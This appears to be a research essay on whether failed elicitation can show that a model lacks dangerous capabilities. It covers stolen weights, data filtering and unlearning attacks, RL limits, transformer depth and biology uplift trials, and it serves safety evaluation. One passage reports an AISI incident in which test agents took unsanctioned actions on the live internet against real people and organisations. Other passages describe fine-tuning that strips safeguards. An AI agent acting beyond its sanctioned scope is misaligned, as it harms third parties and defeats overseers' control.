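Redwood Research proposes forecasting and monitoring improvements in elicitation methods. Monitoring is much less useful after a model is stolen, because the developer can learn that the stolen copy has become dangerous but can't add safeguards to it. The developer then has to rely on forecasts of how good elicitation will be several years ahead. To be safe, forecasters may have to assume such large improvements that hardly any model would pass.

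### Reasons for effort to continue

Cheaper tokens let people try more often. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that token prices fall by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. Scher estimates a factor of 82. At the median rate, an attempt that costs $10,000 today would cost $200 in a year and $4 in two years. At the lowest rate, it would cost about $1,100 in a year and $120 in two.

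Ruiloba Portilla also calculated how quickly the cost of running a well-known index of AI performance is falling. The median estimate was a 73-fold drop per year. A weighted average gave a 32,000-fold drop, but only 27-fold after excluding one threshold distorted by a single expensive early model. Prices are clearly falling fast, but the exact rate is too uncertain to rely on.

These figures probably overstate how quickly one particular model becomes cheaper to attack. Ruiloba Portilla's calculation follows the cheapest model that reaches a given score, so part of the fall in price comes from smaller models replacing larger ones. Someone with stolen weights has to run that particular model, so better chips and software reduce their costs, but the release of a smaller model does not. Falling prices are therefore a better reason to expect that some model will do the task cheaply than that the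 model that failed will.

Extra tokens may also stop helping. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens for models from every period, although that number has generally grown. On AISI's cyber tasks, by contrast, scores were still rising at 50 million tokens. More training can reduce the number of tokens needed. On a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ calculations needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a certain score, while models trained with ten times as many calculations needed 111,000.

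Shared tools can also extend the effort to elicit capabilities from an old model, even when the people who build them have no interest in that model. A scaffold written for this year's model will often run last year's with few changes. In November 2024, the AI Security Institute offered a bounty for new scaffolds that would help to assess dangerous capabilities, and it published dozens of its evaluations for others to use.

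AI agents can do some of the elicitation work, such as writing prompts, building a scaffold, running a thousand attempts and comparing the results, so the cost of elicitation may come to depend more on the price of tokens than on salaries. A new model could also write examples for fine-tuning an old one. But a model that can write good examples can usually do the task itself, so attackers would use the old model only if the new one refused to help or cost too much to run at scale.

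Motives also vary. A hobbyist will probably switch to the next model released, but a state that went to the trouble of stealing a model may have no better one and may keep working on it for years.

According to *The Elicitation Game*, people have elicited hidden capabilities from models "sometimes long after initial release". It is hard to say how typical these late successes are, because people publish them but seldom report the attempts they gave up.

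### Reasons for it to stop

Newer models are the main thing likely to draw attackers away from an old one. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security. At that rate, the best model in two years' time will complete tasks about 34 times as long. Anyone who can use it will have little reason to keep trying with a model that failed two years earlier.

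Evaluators also replace their tests. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were completing the longest tasks in AISI's cyber suite almost every time, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. A suite that the best models nearly always pass can't rank them, so evaluators need to write harder tasks. They have little reason to run old models on the new tasks, or to retest them on the old tasks they failed.

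Safety incidents can interrupt testing. On 28 July 2026, security staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had run one cyber challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most evaluation activity could resume.

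During the pause, AISI tightened control of internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. These changes make testing safer, but the tighter internet control could make it less sensitive. AISI had given agents internet access because attackers have it. If a model now fails because it can't download a tool, that is weak evidence that an attacker who can download it would also fail.

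Developers have stopped work for similar reasons. Muncaster (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* that in August OpenAI also tightened its restrictions on testing Astra, then unreleased. An attacker with a stolen copy would have no reason to respect either kind of pause.

Governments can cut off access too. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports that the White House had asked the two companies not to give AISI their newest models until American authorities had tested them. In October, Britain's AI minister said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name every model, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express). AISI had earlier written that no organisation outside the United States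 had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

Sometimes the effort continues but the public stops hearing about it. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that in June, White House officials told the American testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop publishing its assessments while it continued testing internally. Outsiders who see no new successes from such a unit can't conclude that it has had none.

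If effort declines fast enough, people may never elicit a capability, even if they never stop trying. Suppose they make 1,000 attempts on a model in its first six months, all of which fail, and the number of attempts then halves every six months. However long they continue, they will make only about 1,000 more. If each attempt has one chance in 10,000 of success, the chance that any later attempt succeeds is about 10%.

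Better methods can make up for fewer attempts. If the chance of success per attempt doubles every six months while the number of attempts halves, the chance of a success over the next five years is about 64%, even though people make only about one attempt in the last six months. The argument for delay therefore depends on how quickly methods improve for this task compared with how quickly people lose interest in the model.

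### The dispute over unused ability

Delay is more likely if today's models have large abilities that nobody has yet elicited, which some people call an overhang. The idea is at least as old as GPT-4. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners had "a clue as to the true extent of GPT-4's capability surface" (quoted in Willison, 2023).

Gabriel Alfour, who has studied openly available models at the AI company Conjecture, argued in a 2025 post that the overhang was real and that safety policies ignored it. He wrote that companies move on to the next model before learning what the last one can do, and that researchers put far more work into improving the newest models than into studying GPT-3 or Llama 2. If a policy requires a company to act when a test shows a dangerous ability, the model may have become dangerous long before then. He added in the discussion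 that evaluators will overestimate safety unless they are better at elicitation than the engineers of the next two, five or ten years.

One respondent estimated that the overhang had stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4, reasoning that developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning, which should bring out most easily reached abilities, at least on tasks like those in training. Evaluators could then set a rough limit for messier tasks by assuming that the model could do them as well as the tasks it had trained on. The respondent conceded that spending vastly more on tokens might be worth 6 to 12 months of progress, and that serious elicitation might make models considerably more helpful to someone seeking biological weapons.

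AISI's later results provide a rough check on that estimate. Raising the token cap lengthened the best models' time horizons on cyber tasks about sevenfold. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, that equals about 13 months of progress, slightly above the top of the range. The extra expense would hardly deter an attacker. But cyber tasks benefit more from extra tokens than some other tasks do, and the lower cap was below what a serious user would choose.

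Sceptics asked Alfour to name a useful task that current models fail but could complete with better elicitation. In their experience, models fail at hard programming problems because they reason badly, and no scaffold fixes that. They also objected that the perfect prompt for a task often contains much of the human thinking needed to solve it. Others pointed to METR, which had worked hard on its scaffolds and, by their account, gained less than it would have by waiting six months for a better model.

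Alfour answered that failing to think of examples proves little, because three years earlier nobody could have listed the methods people use now. That is a fair point about future methods, but it would apply equally to a model with no unused ability. A sceptic proposed the better test of whether the best model from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's best if people elicited it as well as they could. Evaluators could run this test on old weights to measure the overhang directly for the tasks they chose.

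A more radical view is that nobody has fully elicited a leading model since about 2018, when Google released the BERT family of language models. Thousands of researchers spent years getting BERT to do different tasks, as they had with the image-recognition model ResNet-50. Now a model leads for only a few months, and the tasks people care about change every couple of years, so nobody has time to find out what any one model can do.

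People who hold this view offer the claim that a strong team with four years, and a tenth of the computing used for the original training, could get today's best systems to automate 95% of AI research tasks. Most of their colleagues would reject this claim, but nobody has run such a project, so no experiment has refuted it. One critic replied that trends and indirect evidence could still make people fairly confident about it. That seems right, since a claim can be improbable before anyone tests it directly. But that confidence would come from the trends, and the failures of much smaller projects would add little to it.

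The same people compare AI with computer chips. Chipmakers turned to multiple processor cores only after the older way of making chips faster stopped working. If a government halted the training of new models, researchers might likewise go back to old models, with years to spend on each. So the current lack of effort on old models is a poor guide to how much effort they would get during a pause.

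### Long resistance in cryptography

Cryptographers have much more experience relying on other people's failed attempts as evidence. They publish a cipher or key-exchange scheme, invite everyone to break it, and trust it more as attacks fail. Two well-known cases had very different outcomes.

The American government adopted the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001, after a public competition. In almost 25 years, nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher. The best-known shortcut against its 128-bit version, from 2011, is only about four times faster than trying every key, which is still far beyond any computer. Attackers have recovered keys from badly built devices, for example by measuring their power use, but the claim about the cipher doesn't cover that kind of attack.

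SIDH, a method for two parties to agree on a secret key, appeared in 2011, and researchers failed to break it for eleven years. SIKE, a scheme built on SIDH, entered the US government's competition for encryption that could withstand quantum computers and was still under consideration in July 2022. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that an ordinary computer could run. It recovered a key at SIKE's lowest proposed security level in about 62 minutes on a single processor core.

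The number of years doesn't explain why one lasted and the other fell. Suppose each year brings the same unknown chance of a break, and every value of that chance was equally likely at the start. After n years without a break, the chance of one in the next year is

1/(n + 2).

This gives a yearly chance of being broken of about 8% for SIDH after 11 years and about 4% for AES after 24. Few banks would rely on AES if they believed that figure, so their confidence must come from something besides its age.

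Part of the confidence in AES comes from the number and variety of people who have tried to break it. AES protects so much of the world's data that breaking it would make a researcher famous, and specialists in many kinds of attack have studied it. Fewer people understood the mathematics behind SIDH. Castryck and Decru broke SIDH using a theorem from 1997, older than the scheme, that earlier attackers had not applied to it. The earlier failures were therefore correlated, like repeated runs of a model with the same faulty scaffold.

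Attacks on weakened versions also provide evidence. The 128-bit version of AES scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers also attack versions with fewer. They had attacks on seven rounds by 2000 and, apart from the 2011 shortcut, still haven't got beyond seven. In SIDH, each party publishes extra information to make the exchange work, and Christophe Petit showed in 2017 that an attacker could use this information to break certain variants. His method didn't break the standard version, but it was a warning, because the 2022 attack exploited the same information.

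Evaluators can look for the same signs in a model's failures. If different teams have used unrelated methods for years, and progress on easier versions of the task stopped long ago, continued failure is good evidence that the model cannot do the task. If each new method gets a little further, one may soon succeed. Few models get enough attention for anyone to tell which is happening. People can study the same cipher for decades and are rewarded for breaking it, but a language model usually has a successor within months.

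## Limits in the model itself

A claim that a capability is infeasible is stronger if it rests on both failed attempts to elicit the capability and a reason why the model itself can't do the task, whatever scaffold is used. The model might lack knowledge that the task requires, further training might be unable to produce the right behaviour, or the architecture might be unable to carry out the computation.

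### Why "possible in principle" is too weak

A language model gives almost every text a probability above zero. To pick the next token, it computes a score zᵢ for each token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

A language model calculates each token's probability using an exponential, which is always positive, so every token has some chance of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. So in principle, any language model could solve any problem whose solution fits within its output limit, even if its weights were random numbers. There are exceptions, because computers round extremely small numbers to zero and many systems never pick the least likely tokens.

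*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines an agent's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once given unlimited tries. Taken literally, that set includes nearly every problem, so the definition needs a cap on the number of tries.

Suppose a model writes a correct solution once in a billion samples. The number of samples needed for an even chance of at least one success is the n that solves

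(1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ = 0.5,

which is about 690 million. If each sample is 10,000 tokens long and a million tokens cost $1, the samples cost about $7 million.

Somebody also has to recognise the correct solution. A person who spent one minute on each sample would need about 1,300 years. An automatic checker would have to be very accurate, because even if it wrongly accepted only one in a million bad samples, it would pass about 690 bad samples and perhaps one good one.

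A better prompt or a little training can change these numbers greatly. If it raises the chance of success to one in a thousand per sample, about 690 samples give an even chance of at least one success. A proposed limit therefore matters much more if it still holds after the model is given tools or a little further training.

### Missing knowledge

A model can't know a fact if its training text left it out and the model can't work it out from other facts. Developers can try to create this limit by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

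The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On a public test of biology related to biological threats, they scored no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately. The test measures factual knowledge, not whether a model could help someone cause harm.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models largely withstood the attack, whereas several hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards that developers added after training.

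The attack was small in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two processors and used 305 million tokens, less than 0.1% of the 550 billion in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the shortage of good training text to be a greater obstacle, and report that building their dataset, along with related datasets and tests, cost over $200,000. They also warn that other attacks might work better than theirs.

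#### Documents in the prompt

Supplying the missing information immediately weakens the limit. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each one, and the models trained on filtered data did well. Circuit-breaking made it harder for a model to use the passage, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplying passages.

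These questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the passage, so the result shows that a filtered model can look up an answer, but not that it could use a stack of documents as well as a specialist would. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that someone who can find the documents could simply read them, so the model may not add much.

#### Stronger filters and a faster recovery

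Deleting whole documents from the training data leaves some related facts in the documents that remain. GPT-2's developers trained it on English text, but it learned basic French from short French phrases quoted in that text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite this case and propose removing individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters.

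The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the largest model matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, and the filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

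In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further than filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting a sample of the medical documents they had filtered out. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At about one billion parameters, this took 0.10 million tokens for a model trained with filtering alone and 2.09 million for one trained with these added steps as well.

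Even the larger figure is far smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, without learning many of the facts that an exam would test. Any estimate of how long a filter will last therefore depends on what counts as recovery. Glarou and Jaggi found that their suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the merely filtered one at the end of a longer attack.

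Filtering can also fail because a model learns closely related material. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) studied a model of genetic sequences whose developers had left a hazardous category out of its training data. Fine-tuning quickly restored some of the excluded knowledge when the training examples were closely related to the test cases, but restored much less when they were distantly related. Even before fine-tuning, the model's internal activity contained some useful information about the excluded category.

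#### Unlearning and relearning

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge that a model has acquired. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether the knowledge is gone. They took facts that a model was supposed to have forgotten, retrained it on some of them, and asked about others that nobody could guess from the first group. The model regained 88% of the accuracy it had on those other facts before unlearning. It couldn't have learned them from the retraining, so they must still have been in the weights.

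When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary encyclopaedia text, the unfiltered models that relied on circuit-breaking soon regained their knowledge of the restricted biology, but the filtered models did not. *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, describes an attack that recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge through prompting alone. It concludes that current methods suppress knowledge without removing it.

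Rathi and Radford compared unlearning with filtering the training data. Among their largest models, a token-filtered model needed 13 times as many training tokens as an unlearned one to catch up with an unfiltered model, while a document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests an intermediate approach, which confines the unwanted knowledge to a designated part of the weights during training so that developers can remove it. This worked better than filtering when some documents were wrongly labelled.

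Missing knowledge limits what a model can do with its weights alone. Tools can supply the knowledge if the model can search documents that contain it, and fine-tuning can supply it if somebody has enough suitable text. A developer can still make a bounded claim, for example that a model resisted fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of a named dataset with named training methods. A developer who filtered the training data also has a reason, before running any test, to expect the model to fail.

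Filtering probably works better for some dangers than for others. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it suits precise facts found in a small share of documents, and note that it has not reliably stopped models from producing toxic text. Breaking into networks relies heavily on ordinary programming and system administration knowledge, which a developer could hardly remove without ruining the model for legitimate work.

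### What reinforcement learning can reach

Reinforcement learning needs successful attempts to reinforce. In a common version, the model writes several answers to the same problem, often eight, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. If all eight are wrong, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from them. If each answer has a 1% chance of being correct, about 8% of groups contain a correct answer, but if the chance is one in a billion, only about eight groups in a billion do.

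*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that standard reinforcement learning can't reach an output whose probability starts at exactly zero. Almost no text has a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the limit is how many samples the training can draw.

#### More attempts from the original model

Researchers measure a model's reach with pass@k, the share of problems that it solves in at least one of k samples.

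*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the original (base) models overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 samples per problem. In another experiment, training raised accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 samples fell.

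A model that makes hundreds of attempts might get some numerical answers right by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had solved 25 that it usually got wrong, and on 24 of these it had reached at least one correct answer by valid reasoning. The base models also caught up in programming, where it is very hard to pass every test by guessing.

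Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, while narrowing the range of problems they could solve. Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, raised the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts (pass@k) for every k they tested. If the base model's weights are available, evaluators should also test it with many samples, because it may solve problems that the finished model no longer solves.

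#### Evidence of new skills

Other researchers have found gains that don't show up in the average. If training lets a model solve 5 new problems in 100 but leaves it unable to solve 10 that it could solve before, pass@256 falls by 5 points. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) retested problems that the base model could not solve and found that the model began to solve some of them during training.

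This is convincing only if the base model also gets a second set of tries at the same problems. A model that solves a problem 0.3% of the time fails 256 tries in a row about 46% of the time, and would then have a 54% chance of solving it at least once in another 256. Some problems would therefore seem to become solvable without training.

Longer training may also matter. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* cites the ProRL experiment, in which the range of problems a model could solve kept growing on some difficult programming tasks and on tasks unlike those in training, but levelled off on others. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 features, or patterns of a model's internal activity, that had no detectable link with reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. It presents them as reasoning behaviour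 that the training built from scratch.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) offers evidence that reinforcement learning both draws out abilities a model already has and adds to them. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts at each. But it solved them 23.5% of the time on average, so these problems were unlikely to reveal an ability that it lacked. The study also found that sustained training produced a modest real improvement in reasoning.

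#### Small gains on each step

The 2026 paper *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* proposes a way for reinforcement learning to produce new abilities by strengthening old ones. If a task has N steps and the model gets each right with independent probability p, it completes the task with probability

P = pᴺ.

On a five-step task with a per-step success rate of p = 0.3, the model succeeds about 0.24% of the time. Raising p to 0.7 increases this to about 17%. Longer tasks benefit far more, measured by the number of samples needed for a 50% chance of at least one success.

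| Steps in the task | Samples needed if each step succeeds 30% of the time | Samples needed if each step succeeds 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 285 | about 4 |
| 10 | about 117,000 | about 24 |
| 20 | about 20 billion | about 870 |

To test the idea, the researchers invented algebra problems, trained models only on single operations, and then gave them problems with two to five operations. Of the problems the models had failed in all 128 samples before training, they now solved 22.6% at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%.

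Some of these abilities may have been rare rather than absent. A model with a success rate of 0.24% would fail on all 128 samples about 73% of the time, but would probably succeed at least once in 1,000. For a 20-step task, the difference between rare and absent matters less, because few people could afford 20 billion samples, while many could afford 870.

Training on single steps also avoids the shortage of successes, because the model never has to complete the long task during training. This only works if somebody can divide the task into steps and grade each one. But the model can lose other skills. In the same experiments, the Llama and Gemma models got noticeably worse at some operations they had previously done well.

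The limit on what reinforcement learning can elicit therefore applies to the model's weights combined with one kind of cheap training. This limit is most likely to hold when the model almost never succeeds, nobody can break the task into gradable steps, and no stronger model can supply demonstrations. For a dangerous capability, the last condition may fail as soon as a stronger model comes out.

### What one pass can compute

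Nearly all current language models are transformers, which produce each token by passing text through a fixed number of layers. A model with 80 layers uses the same 80 whether the prompt has ten words or 100,000. Some problems seem to need more sequential steps as the input grows, so a model that must answer immediately should eventually have too few layers to solve them.

One example is determining whether there is a route from one computer to another, given a list of one-way links between computers. Joining pairs of links finds all routes two links long, joining those finds routes of four, and so on. A route of 1,000 links takes about 10 rounds of joining, and a route of a million takes about 20. The number of rounds grows slowly as routes get longer, but it has no upper limit.

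Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with simple circuits. The class TC⁰ contains problems that can be solved by circuits of a fixed depth whose size grows at most polynomially with the length of the input and whose gates can count how many of their inputs are on. *Let Me Think!* (2025) draws on a proof that such circuits can closely imitate any transformer of fixed depth that answers without writing intermediate steps. Most theorists believe that these circuits can't decide whether two points in a network are connected. If they are right, such a transformer can't do so either once the network is large enough.

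That conclusion depends on an unproven assumption about the circuits. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) credits Chen and colleagues (2024) with the first limits proved without such an assumption for multi-layer transformers of the kind used in language models. It also cites a proof by Hahn (2020) that a simplified transformer can't determine whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones.

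Making the model wider hardly helps. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a transformer of fixed depth can solve problems outside TC⁰ only if its width grows faster than any polynomial in the input's length. Adding layers works much better, and a transformer can solve the network problem if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

#### Writing down intermediate steps

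A model can get around the fixed depth by writing out its reasoning, often called a chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so a result that took all 80 layers to compute is available at the first layer of the next pass. To check whether a string has an odd number of ones, the model can go through it one digit at a time, writing "odd" or "even" after each. Each pass then only has to update the previous word using the next digit.

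*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) summarises the known results, which show that transformers can solve problems believed to lie outside TC⁰ if they write enough steps, and can imitate any computer program if the number of steps is unlimited. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) trained transformers on four arithmetic problems, three of which require steps to be done in sequence. The models learned those three only when they could write intermediate steps.

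*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that a transformer stays within TC⁰, the complexity class that also limits a single pass, if the number of steps it writes before answering grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million tokens, that would be around 20 steps. An evaluator who asks for a brief explanation before the answer may therefore still be testing something close to a single pass.

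Real models also have limited memory and numerical precision, so they can't use unlimited steps. External tools can make up for much of this limitation. A model with a command line can write a short program that searches the network for a route, and the computer then does the sequential work. The model still has to write a correct program, but that is often easier than tracing the route itself.

#### What the proofs leave open

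The proofs show that a model of fixed depth fails on sufficiently long inputs, but most of them don't give the length, so a large model might handle every network that an attacker would encounter. The positive results show only that some setting of the weights would solve the problem, and ordinary training may never find that setting.

Experiments with real models seldom isolate this limit. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* cites early tests of OpenAI's programming model Codex as evidence of limited sequential computation, because the model's success rate fell by a factor of two to three with each extra operation in a chain. But a model that got each step right 33% to 50% of the time would show the same decline, and in that case training on single steps might fix it.

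A model's fixed number of layers limits what it can compute in a single pass. Fine-tuning can't remove this limit, because it changes the weights but not the number of layers. Letting the model write out intermediate steps removes the limit without any training. The proofs of this limit therefore do little to rule out an attack by an agent that can write notes and run programs. They are more relevant to what a model could work out without writing anything a monitor could read.

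### FrontierMath and the limits of older models

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best model scored about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. It also reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, after which Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

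GPT-6 Astra's success shows that anyone who concluded in 2025 that language models couldn't do such mathematics was wrong. As with Cooling Tower, it doesn't show that the older weights could have succeeded with better elicitation. GPT-6 Astra's training may have given it knowledge that the older models lacked, or made it more reliable at each step of a long argument.

The two scores also come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) has 43 problems instead of the original 50, after a revision that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Faults in the questions or the answer key may have caused some of the early failures.

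Larger budgets can account for part of a rise like this, but probably not most of it. The models that McFadyen and colleagues tested gained only about 12 points on FrontierMath when given ten times the budget. The rise on Tier 4 was more than 90 points, though the problems and models differed.

Researchers would learn more by running the 2025 models on the corrected problems with current methods, the kind of retest one of Alfour's critics proposed. They could then fine-tune the models on GPT-6 Astra's solutions to other problems and test them again. If the old models still solved only a few of the corrected problems, that would be good evidence of a limit in their weights, at least for those methods and budgets. If they solved most of the problems after fine-tuning but not before, the old weights could have reached that level only with help from a model that didn't exist in 2025.

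## Limits outside the model

A model can complete a FrontierMath problem by writing a correct solution, but building a nuclear weapon also takes fissile material, specialised factories and years of work by many people, none of which a model's text supplies. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the harmful outcome to a gate and an attacker's resources to a ladder. A model can add rungs such as plans, code and advice, but a state, a trained expert and a beginner start with very different resources.

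Physical work, slow feedback, missing information or a problem that no computer can solve in time may slow or stop an attacker, even one with a perfectly elicited model. Anyone who claims that a dangerous project is infeasible therefore has to specify the attacker as well as the model, the methods and the budget.

### One hard step in a long project

Suppose a project has five independent steps, all of which must succeed, and the attacker gets one try at each. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. Without a model, four of the steps each have a 50% chance of success and the fifth has a 10% chance, so the overall chance is about 0.6%. A model that raises the four easier steps to 90% each raises the overall chance to about 6.6%. If the model doesn't help with the fifth step, the overall chance can't exceed 10%, even if the other four steps are certain to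 succeed.

Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* uses similar arithmetic. Seven steps that each have a 50% chance of success give less than a 1% chance overall, and Olvera concludes that help with some of the steps would leave the odds extremely low. But low odds can still rise a lot. In the five-step example, out of 1,000 groups that tried, about 6 would succeed without the model and about 66 with it.

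The 10% bound also depends on the attacker getting only one try at the fifth step and having no other way to do it.

| Project | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Four steps at 50%, fifth at 10% | 0.6% |
| Four steps at 90%, fifth at 10% | 6.6% |
| Same, with up to ten tries at the fifth step | 43% |
| Same, with unlimited tries, but a 20% chance of being caught after each failure | 23% |
| Four steps at 90%, and another way to do the fifth that works 60% of the time | 39% |

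As with repeated tests of a model, retries help only if the failures don't share a cause. If the fifth step succeeds 10% of the time because only one attacker in ten can get a required material, the other nine will fail however often they try.

### A trial with 153 beginners

Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and find hard to put into words. Better elicitation can improve a model's instructions, but somebody still has to carry them out.

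Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much a model's instructions help. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that imitate parts of the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked without guidance and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each result came from.

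Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have reduced success by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks, but far fewer people did. At the internet group's actual completion rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

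Other results suggest that the model may have helped. The model group did better on four of the five tasks, and on one core task 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

To use more of this information, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The interval includes 1, so the estimate is compatible with no benefit or even some harm, but an average gain of more than about 2.6 times is unlikely. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. For the core tasks together, they estimated a ratio of 1.32,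 although the simple count had slightly favoured the internet group.

#### What the users and the models' age leave open

The trial measured what beginners got out of the models, which may be much less than the models could have provided. Participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, less than AISI's lower cap of 2.5 million for a single cyber task. However, more use of the models didn't predict success at the one task where Hong and colleagues could check, so telling beginners to ask more questions might not have helped.

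In reflections published by METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers warns that such trials might underestimate what a model can do in the world, because users take time to learn and other people may later build tools around the model. The design could also have made success too easy, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one continuous project.

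The results also apply only to mid-2025 models. According to METR, four new leading models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, so models tested this way will usually be old by the time the results are published. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, which made them even less informative.

A later trial with 2026 models would be the best check, but the main follow-up so far is a reanalysis of the 2025 data. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reexamined participants' conversations and notebooks for one task, which included planning that people could do entirely on a computer. The original coding suggested that 56 people in the model group had planned correctly, but only 12 of them (21%) had succeeded at the bench. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable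 plan in their last attempt. If the same 12 were among those 29, the success rate was 41%.

Sixty people in the group requested materials. If all 60 had used a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who plan well may also do more careful manual work. Still, much of what looked like a lack of manual skill was bad planning, often based on a model's advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The researchers therefore expect that future trials could find a larger benefit.

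### How strong a barrier practised skill is

Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentoring, which no amount of reading replaces. If so, practised skill would remain a bottleneck however much models improve.

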